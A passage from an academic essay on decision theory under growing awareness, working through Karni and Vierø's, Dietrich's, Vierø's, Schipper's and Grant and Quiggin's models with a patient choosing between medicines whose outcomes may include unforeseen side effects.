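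The theorem also leaves open the total probability she gives the new states, which adds to the uncertainty. Suppose she gives the side effect a probability of 0.05, divided between s7 and s8 in the same proportion as before. The old medicine is then worth 0.655 and the new one 0.7125 + 0.05v, so she should switch to the old one only if v is below −1.15. A rare side effect therefore changes her choice only if it is much worse than failure, while a common one can change it even if she would prefer it to failure.

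Karni and Vierø accept that a discovery may change how someone ranks her acts. They claim only that the old model "can still provide some guidance" in the new one, and that their theory predicts behaviour at least partially. The guidance is useful in this example because, once the patient has her new probabilities, she does not need to reconsider how she values success and failure. She only has to decide whether she prefers the side effect or a 35% chance of success, which is easier than deciding which medicine to take. She doesn't need this comparison if the side effect is worse than failure, because v is then below 0 and therefore below 0.35, so she should take the old medicine.

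### Dietrich's rule for unaffected outcomes

Other models might restrict v where Karni and Vierø's does not. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, covers a wider range of changes in awareness. He supposes that someone with a complete view of the world could list every outcome in full detail. The agent's own outcomes are sets of these detailed outcomes, and her list can leave some detailed outcomes out or lump several together.

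Dietrich illustrates the difference with a planner deciding where on an island to build a nuclear power plant. The planner may fail to foresee a tsunami at all, or may foresee one without distinguishing between a tsunami from the east and one from the west. The tsunami belongs to the states in this example, but outcomes can be missing or lumped together in the same way. A patient who has never heard of the side effect leaves out an outcome. If she thinks of "failure" as a single outcome and never asks how badly a medicine might fail, she lumps several together.

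Dietrich gives the agent a separate ranking of acts for each context, which is roughly a set of states and outcomes that she might have in view. He then adapts Savage's six axioms to this setting. Like Savage, he does without ready-made lotteries. Their place is taken by acts that depend on events such as coin tosses, which the agent can add to her states when she needs them. (Ten tosses of a fair coin have 1,024 equally likely results, so a bet that yields success on 358 of them gives her almost exactly the 35% chance in the patient's question.)

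He proves that an agent satisfies his axioms if and only if she maximises expected utility in each context and revises her utilities and probabilities by three rules. The rule for utilities says that if she is aware of the same outcomes in two contexts, her utilities for them in one context must be a positive linear transformation of those in the other.

In one of Dietrich's examples, an agent breaks this rule. The outcomes are numbers from 0 to 100, which she groups into bands, and she values each band by its place in the order. Suppose she starts with four bands, worth 1, 2, 3 and 4. The band worth 3 is two-thirds of the way from the lowest value to the highest. If she then splits the band worth 2 into two, she has five bands, worth 1 to 5. The band that was worth 3 is now worth 4, which is three-quarters of the way up, although the band itself hasn't changed. Dietrich's rule forbids this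 because splitting one outcome has changed the relative values of the others.

For old outcomes that survive a discovery, this is the same requirement as Karni and Vierø's. But Dietrich says that utilities sometimes have to change, whereas in Karni and Vierø's model the old utilities can always stay fixed. He has in mind agents who move among several contexts and lose awareness of some outcomes as they do. Suppose someone is aware of outcomes A, B, E and F at work, A, B, C and D at home, and C, D, E and F on holiday. At work, the step from A to B is worth as much to her as the step from E to F. At home, it is worth as much as the step from C to D. On holiday, the step from E to F is worth twice the step from C to D. Any two of these contexts share only two outcomes, which she always ranks in the same order, so she meets the requirement. But no single set of utilities fits all three contexts.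 This can't happen to someone whose awareness only grows, because if she is aware of an outcome both early and late, she is also aware of it in between.

When a discovery adds an outcome, Dietrich's rule doesn't restrict its utility. His theorem is also an equivalence, so we could again choose any v and build preferences that satisfy the axioms. When a discovery splits an old outcome, the rule preserves the utilities of the other outcomes but doesn't restrict those of the parts. A patient who valued failure at 0 could learn to distinguish mild from severe failure, value them at −1 and −3, and obey all three rules.

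It is hard to see how failure could have been worth 0 if every way of failing is worse than 0. Dietrich discusses the same oddity in reverse, when an agent stops distinguishing between two outcomes and values the combination more highly than she valued either. He calls this a "dynamic dominance violation" and says the natural explanation is that the agent no longer has the two cases in mind. His axioms allow such violations, and excluding them requires a further assumption.

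### When the new outcome is part of an old one

The extra assumption that Dietrich considers is that the agent's utilities are "classical". This means that the utility of a lumped outcome is the average of the utilities of the detailed outcomes in it, weighted by how probable each is if the lumped outcome occurs. Both the utilities and the probabilities of the detailed outcomes stay fixed as her awareness changes. Dietrich spells out what follows when outcomes merge, but his definition applies equally when an outcome splits. For the patient it gives

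u(failure) = P(mild | failure)·u(mild) + P(severe | failure)·u(severe).

Suppose failure had a utility of 0, 60% of failures are mild, and after learning of the distinction she values a mild failure at 0.4. Then 0 = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4·v, where v is now the utility of severe failure, so v must be −0.6. Here her old preferences do restrict the new utilities, but through a single equation, which fixes the utility of severe failure only because she has already settled on one for mild failure. If failure had split into three parts, she would have had to value two of them before the equation could determine the third. Without any of those values, the equation implies only that the parts can't all be better than failure was, or all worse.

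Averaging is standard in Jeffrey's decision theory, where the value of a proposition is always the average of the values of the different ways it could be true. After the discovery, the patient can therefore work out what failure in general is worth to her now by averaging the values of the two kinds. The controversial claim is that this average must equal the value she gave to failure before she had thought about the two kinds.

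For that to hold, the 0 must already have been a correctly weighted average of 0.4 and −0.6, even though she had neither number in mind. Dietrich himself doubts that such an agent is realistic. He asks why she fails to see the detail if she can evaluate outcomes as though she saw it. His best defence relies on a distinction between radical and non-radical unawareness. Someone choosing what to cook may forget to consider how salty a dish will be, although she knows what salt tastes like. Her unawareness is non-radical, and her overall opinion of the dish might well reflect her experience of salty food. If the dish has a flavour she has never tasted, her unawareness is radical, and it is much less plausible that her opinion takes the flavour into account. Dietrich leaves open whether the defence works even for non-radical unawareness.

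The constraint is therefore most convincing for oversights. A patient who has lived with high cholesterol for years may have a sound sense of what failure is like overall and only later learn to distinguish mild failures from severe ones. Her old value for failure is then good evidence about the values of the two kinds. If she has just received the diagnosis, she may have assigned failure a 0 because she pictured only mild failures. In that case, when she learns about severe ones, she should lower her value for failure instead of raising her value for mild failure to keep the average at 0.

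The probabilities must also stay the same. If she had believed all along that 90% of failures were mild, the same calculation would have made severe failure worth −3.6 instead of −0.6. The utility of severe failure therefore depends heavily on a proportion that she could not have stated before the discovery. If her doctor tells her the proportion when he explains the distinction, she gains information as well as awareness, and she has no reason to expect the new average to match the old one.

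Finally, the same proportions have to hold whichever medicine she takes. Suppose 80% of the old medicine's failures are mild, but only 40% of the new one's. With mild failure at 0.4 and severe failure at −0.6, the average utility of a failure is 0.2 for the old medicine and −0.2 for the new one. On the second patient's original probabilities, the old medicine fails 35% of the time and the new one 25%. The old medicine's expected utility is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.72, and the new one's is 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.70. She should now take the old medicine, although it fails more often. An averaging rule with a single set of proportions can't capture this difference, because it assigns failure the same utility for both medicines.

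Whether a discovery adds an outcome or splits one can also depend on how the theorist described the old outcomes. Suppose "success" had meant only lower cholesterol, so that discovering the side effect split it into success with the side effect and success without it. Suppose one success in five comes with the side effect, and she values that kind at 0.2. For success as a whole to have been worth 1, success without the side effect must be worth 1.2. This would make sense if she had always marked success down a little for possible complications. If complications had never crossed her mind, she was presumably picturing success without the side effect when she assigned success a value of 1, so she has no reason to raise that value to 1.2.

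### Recording preferences and guiding choices

How much it matters that v is free depends on the purpose of the theory. Many economists treat preferences as whatever a person's choices reveal, and Karni and Vierø say in *Awareness of Unawareness* that they follow this method. On this view, a utility function summarizes how someone ranks her options. The patient's value for the side effect is part of her posterior ranking, so the economist has to find it out, and the theory isn't incomplete for leaving it open. Expected utility theory doesn't determine how much the traveller likes Bangkok either. Karni and Vierø defend leaving the probabilities of new states open on these grounds, and the same defence applies to the utility of a new outcome, although they don't make it themselves.

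A record like this can still yield predictions. If an economist who knows the second patient's probabilities sees her stay with the new medicine after the discovery, he can infer that v is at least 0.35. He can then predict that she would rather have the side effect than a 30% chance of success. Until he sees her make a choice involving the side effect, though, he can predict only her choices among options that don't depend on it.

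Unlike the economist, the patient can't consult her posterior preference between the medicines, because she is still trying to form it. The theory helps her by breaking the problem into parts, so that she only has to compare the side effect with a simple gamble. She has to make that comparison herself, because the axioms don't determine its result.

Philosophers such as Steele and Stefánsson ask what rationality requires of someone whose awareness has grown. One possible answer is that her preferences must be consistent with each other, but her tastes are up to her. The utility of a newly discovered side effect would then be up to her, just as it is up to her whether she likes Cardiff. This is a good answer if she has an attitude to the outcome as soon as she discovers it, as someone does who learns that a medicine causes headaches. It is less satisfactory if she doesn't yet know what to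 think of the outcome, because any utility would be consistent with her old preferences and she wants a reason to choose one.

Lancaster, whose complaint about new goods Karni and Vierø quote, argued in his work on consumer theory that people want goods for their characteristics, such as the warmth of a coat or the speed of a car. If a new good only combines familiar characteristics in a new way, people's existing preferences over characteristics imply how much they will want it. We could treat some new outcomes similarly. When syphilis appeared in Europe after Columbus, people already knew about pain and disfigurement, so someone hearing of the disease for the first time could have judged much of its badness from those.

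Unlike the axioms, this approach gives v a value before she makes any comparison involving the new outcome, but it requires more assumptions. She needs preferences over combinations of characteristics that she may never have encountered together, and two symptoms can be worse together than the sum of their separate effects on utility. The approach also works only if the list of characteristics is complete. If the new outcome has a characteristic unlike any she knows, she has to decide how much it matters to her, and her old preferences again don't determine this.

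## Can an outcome be given a utility before it is discovered?

So far the patient has valued the side effect only after hearing of it. But she has to choose a medicine before then, and she may suspect that a newly trialled one will have an effect nobody has foreseen. She can't act on that suspicion in Karni and Vierø's 2013 model, because she treats her list of outcomes as complete. The final version of their *Awareness of Unawareness*, published in 2017, removes this restriction and assigns a utility to outcomes that she can't imagine and that may not exist.

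### The catch-all outcome

Karni and Vierø add a single item, x, to the list of outcomes. It stands for "none of the outcomes I know of", so for the patient it means anything other than success or failure. She doesn't need to know whether there are no such outcomes, one, or many.

With x on the list there are nine states, as there were with c3:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 | s8 | s9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
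| a1 (old medicine) | success | failure | success | failure | x | x | success | failure | x |
| a2 (new medicine) | success | success | failure | failure | success | failure | x | x | x |

When she drew up the table with c3, she knew what c3 was. Here, she can describe s1 to s4 fully but s5 to s9 only in part. In s7, she knows that the old medicine succeeds, but the new one does something she cannot describe. In s9, both medicines do something unforeseen, and not necessarily the same thing.

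### Which bets can yield x?

To derive a utility for x from the patient's preferences, we need options that involve x and that she can compare. A bet that yields x in s1 won't do, because in s1 both medicines succeed and nothing new turns up to give her. In s7 the new medicine has an effect that is neither success nor failure, so someone could offer her a bet that yields that effect, whatever it turns out to be.

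Karni and Vierø accept only bets that someone could settle once the true state is known. An act may therefore yield x in s5 to s9 but not in s1 to s4. Three possible results in each of nine states would give 3⁹ = 19,683 acts, and this rule leaves 2⁴ × 3⁵ = 3,888 of them. Both medicines qualify because neither yields x in the first four states, but the option "x for certain" is excluded because it yields x in every state.

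Karni and Vierø give two reasons for not adding x to Anscombe and Aumann's framework as an ordinary outcome, though that would have been simpler. First, the patient would have to rank options such as getting x for certain or having a 30% chance of it, as though she knew x existed and could form an opinion about receiving it. Second, that framework fixes the states in advance instead of building them from the outcomes, so it would have no natural way to represent the probability of a discovery, or how that probability changes once she has made one.

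### Measuring u(x)

The method that gave Bangkok a utility of 0.75 compared a certain trip to Bangkok with a lottery. We can't offer the patient x for certain, so we have to confine the comparison to s5 to s9. Consider two options that both yield failure in s1 to s4. In the other five states, one yields x, and the other yields success with probability p and failure otherwise. If she is indifferent when p is 0.5, then x has utility 0.5 on the scale where success is 1 and failure is 0. If she likes x better than success or less than failure, we rearrange the comparison as we did for c3.

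This works only if her answer doesn't depend on what she would get in s1 to s4. Suppose she is indifferent at p = 0.5 when those states yield failure, but at p = 0.8 when they yield success. The utility of x would then vary from act to act. Karni and Vierø rule this out with an axiom they call separability. If two options differ only in s5 to s9, and each yields the same thing throughout those five states, her ranking of them must not depend on what they both yield in the other states.

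They add this axiom because independence does not imply it on its own when x is unavailable in some states. But their model contains another axiom, extended indifference, and the two together do imply it. In the 2017 model the patient ranks lotteries over whole acts, and extended indifference requires her to care only about the chance of each outcome in each state, however the lottery produces it. Imagine two coin tosses:

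| | heads | tails |
|---|---|---|
| first toss | success in s1 to s4, x in s5 to s9 | failure in s1 to s4, chance p of success in s5 to s9 |
| second toss | success in s1 to s4, chance p of success in s5 to s9 | failure in s1 to s4, x in s5 to s9 |

Both tosses give her an even chance of success or failure in s1 to s4, and an even chance of x or the lottery in s5 to s9, so she must be indifferent between them. Since she ranks lotteries over acts by expected utility, replacing the lottery with x must make the same difference to her whether s1 to s4 yield success or failure. So if she is indifferent between x and the lottery in one case, she must be indifferent in the other. Someone who thinks that x should not have a single utility must therefore reject independence or extended indifference, as well as separability.

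### Fear and excitement

Karni and Vierø prove that a decision maker satisfies their axioms if and only if she ranks acts by an extended form of expected utility. For the patient, the value of an act f that contains no lotteries is

V(f) = [π(s1)·u(f(s1)) + … + π(s4)·u(f(s4))] + [π(s5)·u\*(f(s5)) + … + π(s9)·u\*(f(s9))].

Here π gives the probabilities of the states, and u is her utility function for success and failure. The function u\* agrees with u on those two outcomes and also gives the utility of the unknown, u\*(x), or u(x) for short. Her preferences determine the probabilities uniquely and the utilities up to the usual choice of zero and unit. If she gives each of s5 to s9 probability zero, she is an ordinary expected utility maximiser and u(x) has no effect on her choices.

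The number u(x) measures how the patient feels about encountering something unknown. Karni and Vierø interpret a high value as excitement and a low one as fear. If two patients both value success at 1 and failure at 0, the one with a u(x) of 0.9 is more excited by the unknown than the one with a u(x) of −2. The comparison needs this shared scale, since otherwise the difference could come from the choice of units.

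Someone can fear the unknown without thinking it likely. We can measure the probability separately by using bets with familiar prizes, because these don't involve the value of x. Suppose a bet yields success if either medicine turns out to have an unforeseen effect, and failure if not. If the patient is indifferent between this bet and a 20% chance of success, she gives s5 to s9 a total probability of 0.2.

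The distinction also affects how to interpret the experiment by Mengel and her colleagues, in which people who had known little about the possible states later chose high-variance lotteries less often. According to Karni and Vierø, Ma and Schipper suggest that these participants probably still suspected that they were unaware of some states. If so, their caution might reflect their attitude to the unknown rather than a change in their attitude to known risks.

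### Choosing a medicine before the discovery

Suppose the patient has the same probabilities as the earlier patient who had just learnt of c3 and had to decide how bad it was: 0.4 for s1, 0.2 for s2, 0.12 for s3, 0.08 for s4, 0.15 for s7 and 0.05 for s8. In s7 and s8 the new medicine now does something unforeseen, so the chance of that is 0.2.

The calculation is also the same, with u(x) in place of the utility of c3. The old medicine is worth 0.67 and the new one 0.6 + 0.2·u(x), so she should take the new one if u(x) is above 0.35. But she has to judge whether it is without being able to describe x.

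If she ignored the possibility of surprises, as in the 2013 model, she would have the same probabilities the other patient had before the discovery, and she would take the new medicine. In the 2017 model, she takes the old medicine if u(x) is, say, 0.2.

Karni and Vierø show that excitement can also reverse a choice. Suppose s1 to s4 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.12 and 0.08, with s7 and s8 as before. Among the first four states, the old medicine is slightly more likely to succeed, so a patient who ignored surprises would take it. With surprises included, the old medicine has an expected utility of 0.77 and the new one has 0.6 + 0.2·u(x). If she finds the unknown so attractive that u(x) is 1.2, the new one has an expected utility of 0.84 and she takes it.

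The catch-all outcome can also stand for outcomes a person knows about but has overlooked. Karni and Vierø point out that people list only the outcomes that seem relevant to a decision, such as arriving late or not at all when they plan a journey, and may worry that they have left something out. If x stands for "a relevant outcome I forgot to list", the same analysis gives a probability for having forgotten something and a utility for the worry. An experienced traveller has some basis for both numbers, since she can remember what she forgot on earlier trips. The patient has much less basis for valuing an effect unlike any she knows.

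### How could an observer tell that she expects surprises?

The bets described so far mention the possibility of an unforeseen effect, so offering them might give her the idea. Karni and Vierø therefore propose two bets that mention only s1 to s4. Bet b1 yields success in s1 and s3, the two of these states where the old medicine works, and failure otherwise. Bet b2 yields success in s1 and s2, where the new medicine works, and failure otherwise.

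For someone who has only the first four states in mind, b1 is a copy of the old medicine and b2 is a copy of the new one, so she should rank the bets as she ranks the medicines. If she is indifferent between the bets but not between the medicines, or strictly prefers one bet but does not strictly prefer the corresponding medicine, she must have other states in mind.

The first patient in the last section shows the second pattern if her u(x) is 0.2. For her, b1 is worth 0.52 and b2 is worth 0.60, so she bets on the new medicine, but she takes the old one. An observer can conclude that something outside the four states is deterring her. If her u(x) were 0.5, she would both bet on the new medicine and take it. She would expect surprises just as much, but her choices would match those of someone who had never considered them. The test can therefore confirm awareness of unawareness but can't rule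 it out.

Her choices also depend on how she understands a bet that does not mention s7, which Karni and Vierø deliberately leave up to her. If she takes b1 to be a bet that the old medicine will work, then it also yields success in s7 and is worth 0.67 to her, so she now prefers b1 to b2. If u(x) is 0.2, she also takes the old medicine, and the mismatch disappears. If u(x) is 0.5, she takes the new one, and a mismatch appears. Either mismatch would show that she has more than four states in mind, but an observer would need to know how she read the bets to infer whether she fears the unknown or welcomes it.

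### When part of the unknown becomes known

Suppose researchers now identify the side effect c3. The patient's known outcomes are then success, failure and c3, and the catch-all outcome shrinks to "none of these three", which we can call x′. Each medicine now has four possible outcomes, so there are 4² = 16 states. The original s1 to s4 are unchanged. Each of s5 to s8 splits in two, according to whether the unforeseen effect is c3 or something still unknown. State s9 splits in four because both medicines have an unforeseen effect in that state.

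Karni and Vierø link the patient's preferences before and after the discovery with three axioms. The first, invariant risk preferences, carries over from the 2013 model and fixes the utilities of success and failure. The other two are forms of awareness consistency, and both preserve ratios of probabilities. One applies to bets on s1 to s4. The other applies to bets on s5 to s9 and treats each of those old states as a whole, though it has now split. The patient gave s7 three times the probability of s8, so the two parts of s7 must together remain three times as probable as the two parts of s8. No axiom fixes the ratio between the probability of s1 to s4 as a group and that of s5 to s9, or how much of s7's probability goes to c3.

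A decision maker's sense of ignorance is the probability she leaves for things still unknown. Karni and Vierø allow a discovery to decrease it, increase it or leave it unchanged. When explorers mapped a new region of the Earth, there was less left to find, so their sense of ignorance could reasonably shrink. The discovery of atoms and of the structure of DNA answered some questions but opened new fields, and scientists could reasonably conclude that they had known less than they thought.

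Bets also reveal these changes. Before the discovery, the patient thought a bet on something unforeseen was as good as a 20% chance of success. If she now thinks a bet on something beyond c3 is only as good as a 4% chance, her sense of ignorance has fallen from 0.2 to 0.04. If it had stayed at 0.2 while c3 received a probability of 0.16, only 0.64 would be left for s1 to s4, and their probabilities would have to fall to 0.32, 0.16, 0.096 and 0.064 to keep their ratios. In the 2013 model, the sense of ignorance is zero before and after every discovery.

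### The old u(x) does not restrict the value of what is found

Suppose u(x) was 0.5, so that before the discovery the new medicine was worth 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70 against the old one's 0.67, and the patient preferred the new one. After the discovery, c3 takes 0.16 of the 0.2 that she had reserved for surprises:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s7, c3 | s7, still unknown | s8, c3 | s8, still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
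| a1 (old medicine) | success | failure | success | failure | success | success | failure | failure |
| a2 (new medicine) | success | success | failure | failure | c3 | x′ | c3 | x′ |
| probability | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Now that she knows what c3 is, she finds it dreadful and values it at −1. She still values the remaining unknown at 0.5. The new medicine's value has fallen to 0.6 − 0.16 + 0.02 = 0.46, while the old one is still worth 0.67, so she switches to it. She would have stayed with the new medicine if she had valued c3 above about 0.31.

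This change of mind violates none of the axioms. Karni and Vierø's theorem on updating covers her probabilities and her utilities for known outcomes, but not the utility of x. They explain that they don't need it to describe how her beliefs change, and that adding it would be "a straightforward exercise". But the axioms they use to link the two levels of awareness don't compare the old x with either c3 or x′. She could have valued x at 0.5 and then c3 at 2, or at −50, and her preferences for x′ could have changed too.

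In the 2017 model, u(x) is the patient's utility for the prospect of finding something unknown. She uses it to choose before the discovery, and it doesn't restrict the value of what she finds. The model lacks the assumptions needed to determine whether a rational patient should make u(x) and that later value agree on average.

### A long series of discoveries

The 2017 model covers one discovery, but a person planning for many years can expect several. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø 2021) extends the theory to a series of periods, and the decision maker may discover new outcomes in any of them.

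The number of possible histories grows fast. With two acts and one known outcome, each act can lead to that outcome or to x, so the first period has four states. If nothing new turns up, the second period also has four. If one act reveals something new, which can happen in two ways, the list of outcomes grows by one and the second period has nine states. If both acts reveal something new, the list may grow by two, which gives sixteen states. There are therefore 4 + 9 + 9 + 16 = 38 possible histories after two periods, and 618 after three. With a fixed list of outcomes and four states per period, there would be 16 and 64.

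At the start, the decision maker can't distinguish between most of the discoveries she might make. Vierø handles this with the axiom "unknowns are unknowns", under which the decision maker assigns the same value to everything she can't yet describe, regardless of when she would find it or which act would reveal it. She knows a given discovery will probably turn out better or worse than this value, but she doesn't expect to be wrong in any particular direction.

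A further axiom requires the patient's attitude to the unknown to stay the same after each discovery. If she valued x at 0.5 and then discovered a side effect worth −1, she must still value x′ at 0.5, as she did in the example above. The 2017 model allowed this but did not require it. Vierø remarks that extending the earlier theorem to the utility of the unknown was less straightforward than she and Karni had claimed.

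Since the utility of the unknown now never changes, we can conveniently set it to zero. Subtracting 0.5 from each of the patient's utilities puts success at 0.5, failure at −0.5, the unknown at 0 and the side effect at −1.5. A positive utility then means she prefers an outcome to the unknown. To value a plan, she multiplies the utility of each known outcome by its probability, discounts later periods and adds up the results, leaving out anything she can't yet describe because it would add zero.

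When the agent discovers an outcome, she gives it its own utility and may change her plan. She can still think the old plan was right given what she was aware of when she made it. Her forecasts of her own future utilities are limited in the same way, because she has to value any outcome she might discover by next year as if it would still be unknown then.

Vierø calls the constant attitude to the unknown perhaps the most controversial of her axioms. Under this axiom, a decision maker can't become more pessimistic after a series of bad surprises, or more optimistic because she thinks the worst ones are behind her. Vierø defends it by arguing that a new outcome could have any utility on a continuum, and that finding one with a given utility doesn't prevent another from having the same utility. In effect, the decision maker draws utilities with replacement from a distribution she knows nothing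 about.

This is a good answer to the optimist, because a bad discovery does not use up the bad outcomes, but it is a poor answer to the pessimist. Someone who draws three black balls in a row, with replacement, from an urn of unknown composition has a reason to expect more black balls. Similarly, if the patient knew nothing about the distribution beforehand, she should learn from her early discoveries. The axiom is easier to accept if u(x) only measures how much she enjoys or dreads novelty, since that can stay constant whatever she finds. But Vierø also interprets u(x) as an expectation about the average quality of undiscovered outcomes, which ought to change with the evidence.

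### Surprises and asset prices

Vierø applies the model to a market with one representative consumer and one asset, which pays a dividend in each period. Dividends stand for whatever happens to the business, and at first the consumer knows of only one possible dividend. For example, a firm makes plastic for water bottles, and then someone invents a 3D printer that can use it, or finds that the plastic is toxic. The consumer knows that something like this might happen and gives every unknown dividend the value zero, the normalised value of the unknown.

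As long as nothing new happens, her expectations of future prices stay constant and turn out to be correct. If a new dividend appears in the second period and is better than the value she gave the unknown, the asset's price in that period is higher than she expected. Consumption becomes cheaper relative to the asset because more of it is available than she had planned for.

A surprise dividend can affect prices even after dividends return to normal. Suppose a new dividend appears in the first period and the familiar one returns in the second. The second-period price will usually differ from the consumer's original forecast, because she now counts the new dividend among the possible future dividends. The exception is when her coefficient of relative risk aversion, a standard measure of how strongly she dislikes proportional risks to her consumption, is exactly 1.

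Vierø concludes that growing awareness makes both prices and price expectations more volatile. Her model has only one investor, so this result doesn't depend on disagreement between investors. The model shows how surprises could move prices, but she doesn't test it against market data, so it gives no estimate of how much real volatility comes from growing awareness.

### The problem of unseen species

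Statisticians faced a similar problem long before economists did. A naturalist in unfamiliar country may come across an animal she has never heard of, such as a giant panda, and has to judge how probable it is that the next animal she sees will belong to a new species. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, traces one rule for this to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who proposed it in 1838. If she knew of t species at the start and has since observed N animals, n of them from a particular known species, then the next animal belongs to that species with probability (n + 1)/(N + t + 1), and to a new one with probability 1/(N + t + 1).

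A doctor could use De Morgan's rule to track the outcomes of a new medicine. She starts with two known outcomes, success and failure, and sees 12 successes and 5 failures in 17 patients. For the next patient, the rule gives success a probability of 13/20, failure 6/20 and something new 1/20. If that patient has a side effect the doctor has never seen, the probabilities become 13/21 for success, 6/21 for failure, 1/21 for the side effect and 1/21 for something else new.

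Zabell explains the rule with an urn that contains one black ball and a ball of a different colour for each known species. Whenever the naturalist draws a coloured ball, she puts it back with another of the same colour. Whenever she draws the black ball, she puts it back with a ball of a new colour. There is always one black ball, so the chance of a new species falls as the urn fills up.

Zabell justifies the rule using work by the mathematician John Kingman. Before the naturalist has seen a panda, she can't assign a probability to "panda, crow, panda", but she can assign one to the pattern in which the first and third animals belong to one species and the second to another. If she treats all patterns with the same group sizes as equally likely, the possible probability assignments have a simple mathematical structure, and a natural choice among them leads to De Morgan's rule for someone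 who starts with no known species.

Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows that De Morgan's rule satisfies reverse Bayesianism. In the doctor's figures, for example, the ratio of success to failure is 13 to 6 both before and after the side effect appears. Two more general rules also satisfy reverse Bayesianism, but equal treatment of patterns is not enough to guarantee it.

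The most general of the three rules has two parameters, α and θ. After T observations of k different kinds, the probability of something new is (αk + θ)/(T + θ). With α = 0.5 and θ = 1, someone who has seen the same thing ten times gives novelty a probability of 1.5/11, or about 0.14. This rises to 2/12, or about 0.17, if the eleventh observation is new, and falls to 1.5/12, or 0.125, if it is familiar. So a discovery can increase the sense of ignorance under this rule, whereas every observation reduces it under De Morgan's rule.

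Karni and Vierø object that the species rules derive probabilities from the structure of the sampling problem, while their own model uses the decision maker's subjective probability of a discovery. Schipper largely answers this objection by deriving the rules from preferences over bets. The parameters α and θ then describe the decision maker, and an observer could infer them from her choices.

Their other objection, that the species rules assign no utility to a new species before or after anyone finds it, still stands. Even in Schipper's version, the bets pay ordinary amounts that depend on whether something new turns up, and nobody receives the new thing itself. The rules are enough for a naturalist who only wants to predict what she will see. The doctor can use them to estimate how often the new medicine will do something unforeseen, but to decide whether to prescribe it she also needs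 a value for u(x), which counting cases won't provide.

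## Should the unknown outcome have one utility, an extreme one or a range?

The patient who suspects that the new medicine will surprise her needs a value for u(x), the utility of the unknown outcome. The old medicine is worth 0.67 and the new one 0.6 + 0.2·u(x), so she should take the new one only if u(x) is above 0.35. Karni and Vierø assume in their 2017 model that she uses the same number for every act and every state. Some theorists would let her have several. Others would make the number so extreme that it overrides everything else, or replace it with a range.

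### Different acts, different unknowns

Suppose a third medicine, a3, comes onto the market together with a2 and does equally well in tests. The patient gives each of them a probability of 0.6 for success, 0.2 for failure and 0.2 for something unforeseen. But the unforeseen effects of drugs in a2's family have mostly been good, while those of drugs in a3's family have mostly been bad. She therefore values an unforeseen effect of a2 at 0.5 and one of a3 at 0.2. This makes a2 worth 0.70 and a3 worth 0.64, so she prefers a2 to the old medicine and the old medicine to a3.

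No single u(x) fits these preferences. She can prefer a2 to the old medicine only if u(x) is above 0.35, and the old medicine to a3 only if u(x) is below 0.35. An observer who used the 2017 model would have to call her irrational.

In *Lost in objective translation*, Vierø (2022) makes this point with two vaccines that have identical scientific descriptions and differ only in name. Someone expects a pleasant surprise from one and a nasty surprise from the other, so she prefers the first to going unvaccinated, and going unvaccinated to the second. An observer who labels both of them "vaccine" will conclude that she prefers being vaccinated to going unvaccinated and also the reverse. Vierø blames the observer's model for this apparent contradiction. Her own 2021 model had the same limitation because of its axiom that "unknowns are unknowns".

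People seem to expect different surprises from different acts. Vierø suggests that someone might expect good surprises from artificial intelligence in radiology and bad ones from artificial intelligence in warfare. COVID-19 vaccine sceptics worried about side effects that nobody had yet seen. Drug companies, however, have reason to hope for unforeseen effects, since one that appeared while sildenafil was in trials for another condition led to Viagra.

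In the new model, a decision maker can have several unknowns in mind, such as "something good", "something terrible" and "a minor inconvenience". If the patient has one good and one bad unknown in mind, each medicine has four possible outcomes, and the two original medicines give 16 states instead of nine. State s9, in which both medicines do something unforeseen, becomes four states, because each surprise could be good or bad.

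Nobody else can check which of these finer states has occurred. If the new medicine has an unforeseen effect, her doctor can confirm that it is neither success nor failure, but not that it is the "something terrible" she had in mind, so nobody could settle a bet on "something terrible". Vierø keeps the nine states that an observer can describe and lets the value of x vary with the act and the state.

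To allow this, she applies the extended indifference axiom only to options that can't yield x. Two options that can yield x need not be equally good just because their chances match. Bets with familiar prizes still determine her probabilities and her utilities for known outcomes, and she measures the utilities of unknown outcomes against these known utilities. Two further axioms make her comparisons in different states consistent with one another. If she likes one option at least as well as another in each of two separate groups of states, she must also like it at least as well in the combined group. And if two options are equally good outside some group of states, she must rank them by how they compare inside it.

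The value of the new medicine is then

V(a2) = 0.6 + 0.15·uₓ(s7, a2) + 0.05·uₓ(s8, a2),

where uₓ(s7, a2) is the value she puts on an unforeseen effect of a2 in state s7. The old medicine works in s7 and fails in s8. She might fear that a body which resists the old medicine will also react badly to the new one, and so value the surprise at 0.5 in s7 but at −0.5 in s8. The new medicine is then worth 0.65, and she keeps to the old one.

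An observer can test whether someone has more than one unknown in mind by looking for two options that yield the same known outcomes in every state but one, and something unforeseen in that one. If she strictly prefers one option, she must expect a different surprise from each. But the observer can't find out how many unknowns she has in mind, because any unknown between the best and the worst is equivalent to a lottery over those two. A model with two unknowns is therefore enough. For example, if "something good" is worth 1 to her and "something terrible" is worth −1, then a surprise worth 0.2 is equivalent to a 60% chance of the good one and a 40% chance of the terrible one.

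This flexibility makes her choices harder to predict. In the 2017 model, an observer could measure u(x) from her attitude to a2 and use it to predict whether she would take a3. Now he can infer nothing about a3 from her attitude to a2, and he could explain almost any ranking of new medicines by giving each its own value for surprises.

The new model is also of little help to the patient. A drug family's record is a good reason to expect different surprises from a2 and a3, but someone who distrusted a vaccine because of its name would satisfy the axioms just as well.

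### Surprises worse than anything known

Grant and Quiggin (2014), in *A preference model for choice subject to surprise*, assume that unforeseen outcomes are always extreme. In their model, the known outcomes are sums of money between a worst and a best. They add two unforeseen outcomes, an unfavourable one that ranks below the worst sum and a favourable one that ranks above the best.

The decision maker first sorts her acts into three groups. Any act that might lead to the unfavourable outcome goes into the bottom group, even if it might also lead to the favourable one. Acts that might lead only to the favourable one go into the top group, and acts with no unforeseen outcomes go into the middle. She ranks every act in a higher group above every act in a lower one. Within a group, she compares acts by treating the unfavourable outcome as if it were the worst known outcome and the favourable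 one as if it were the best.

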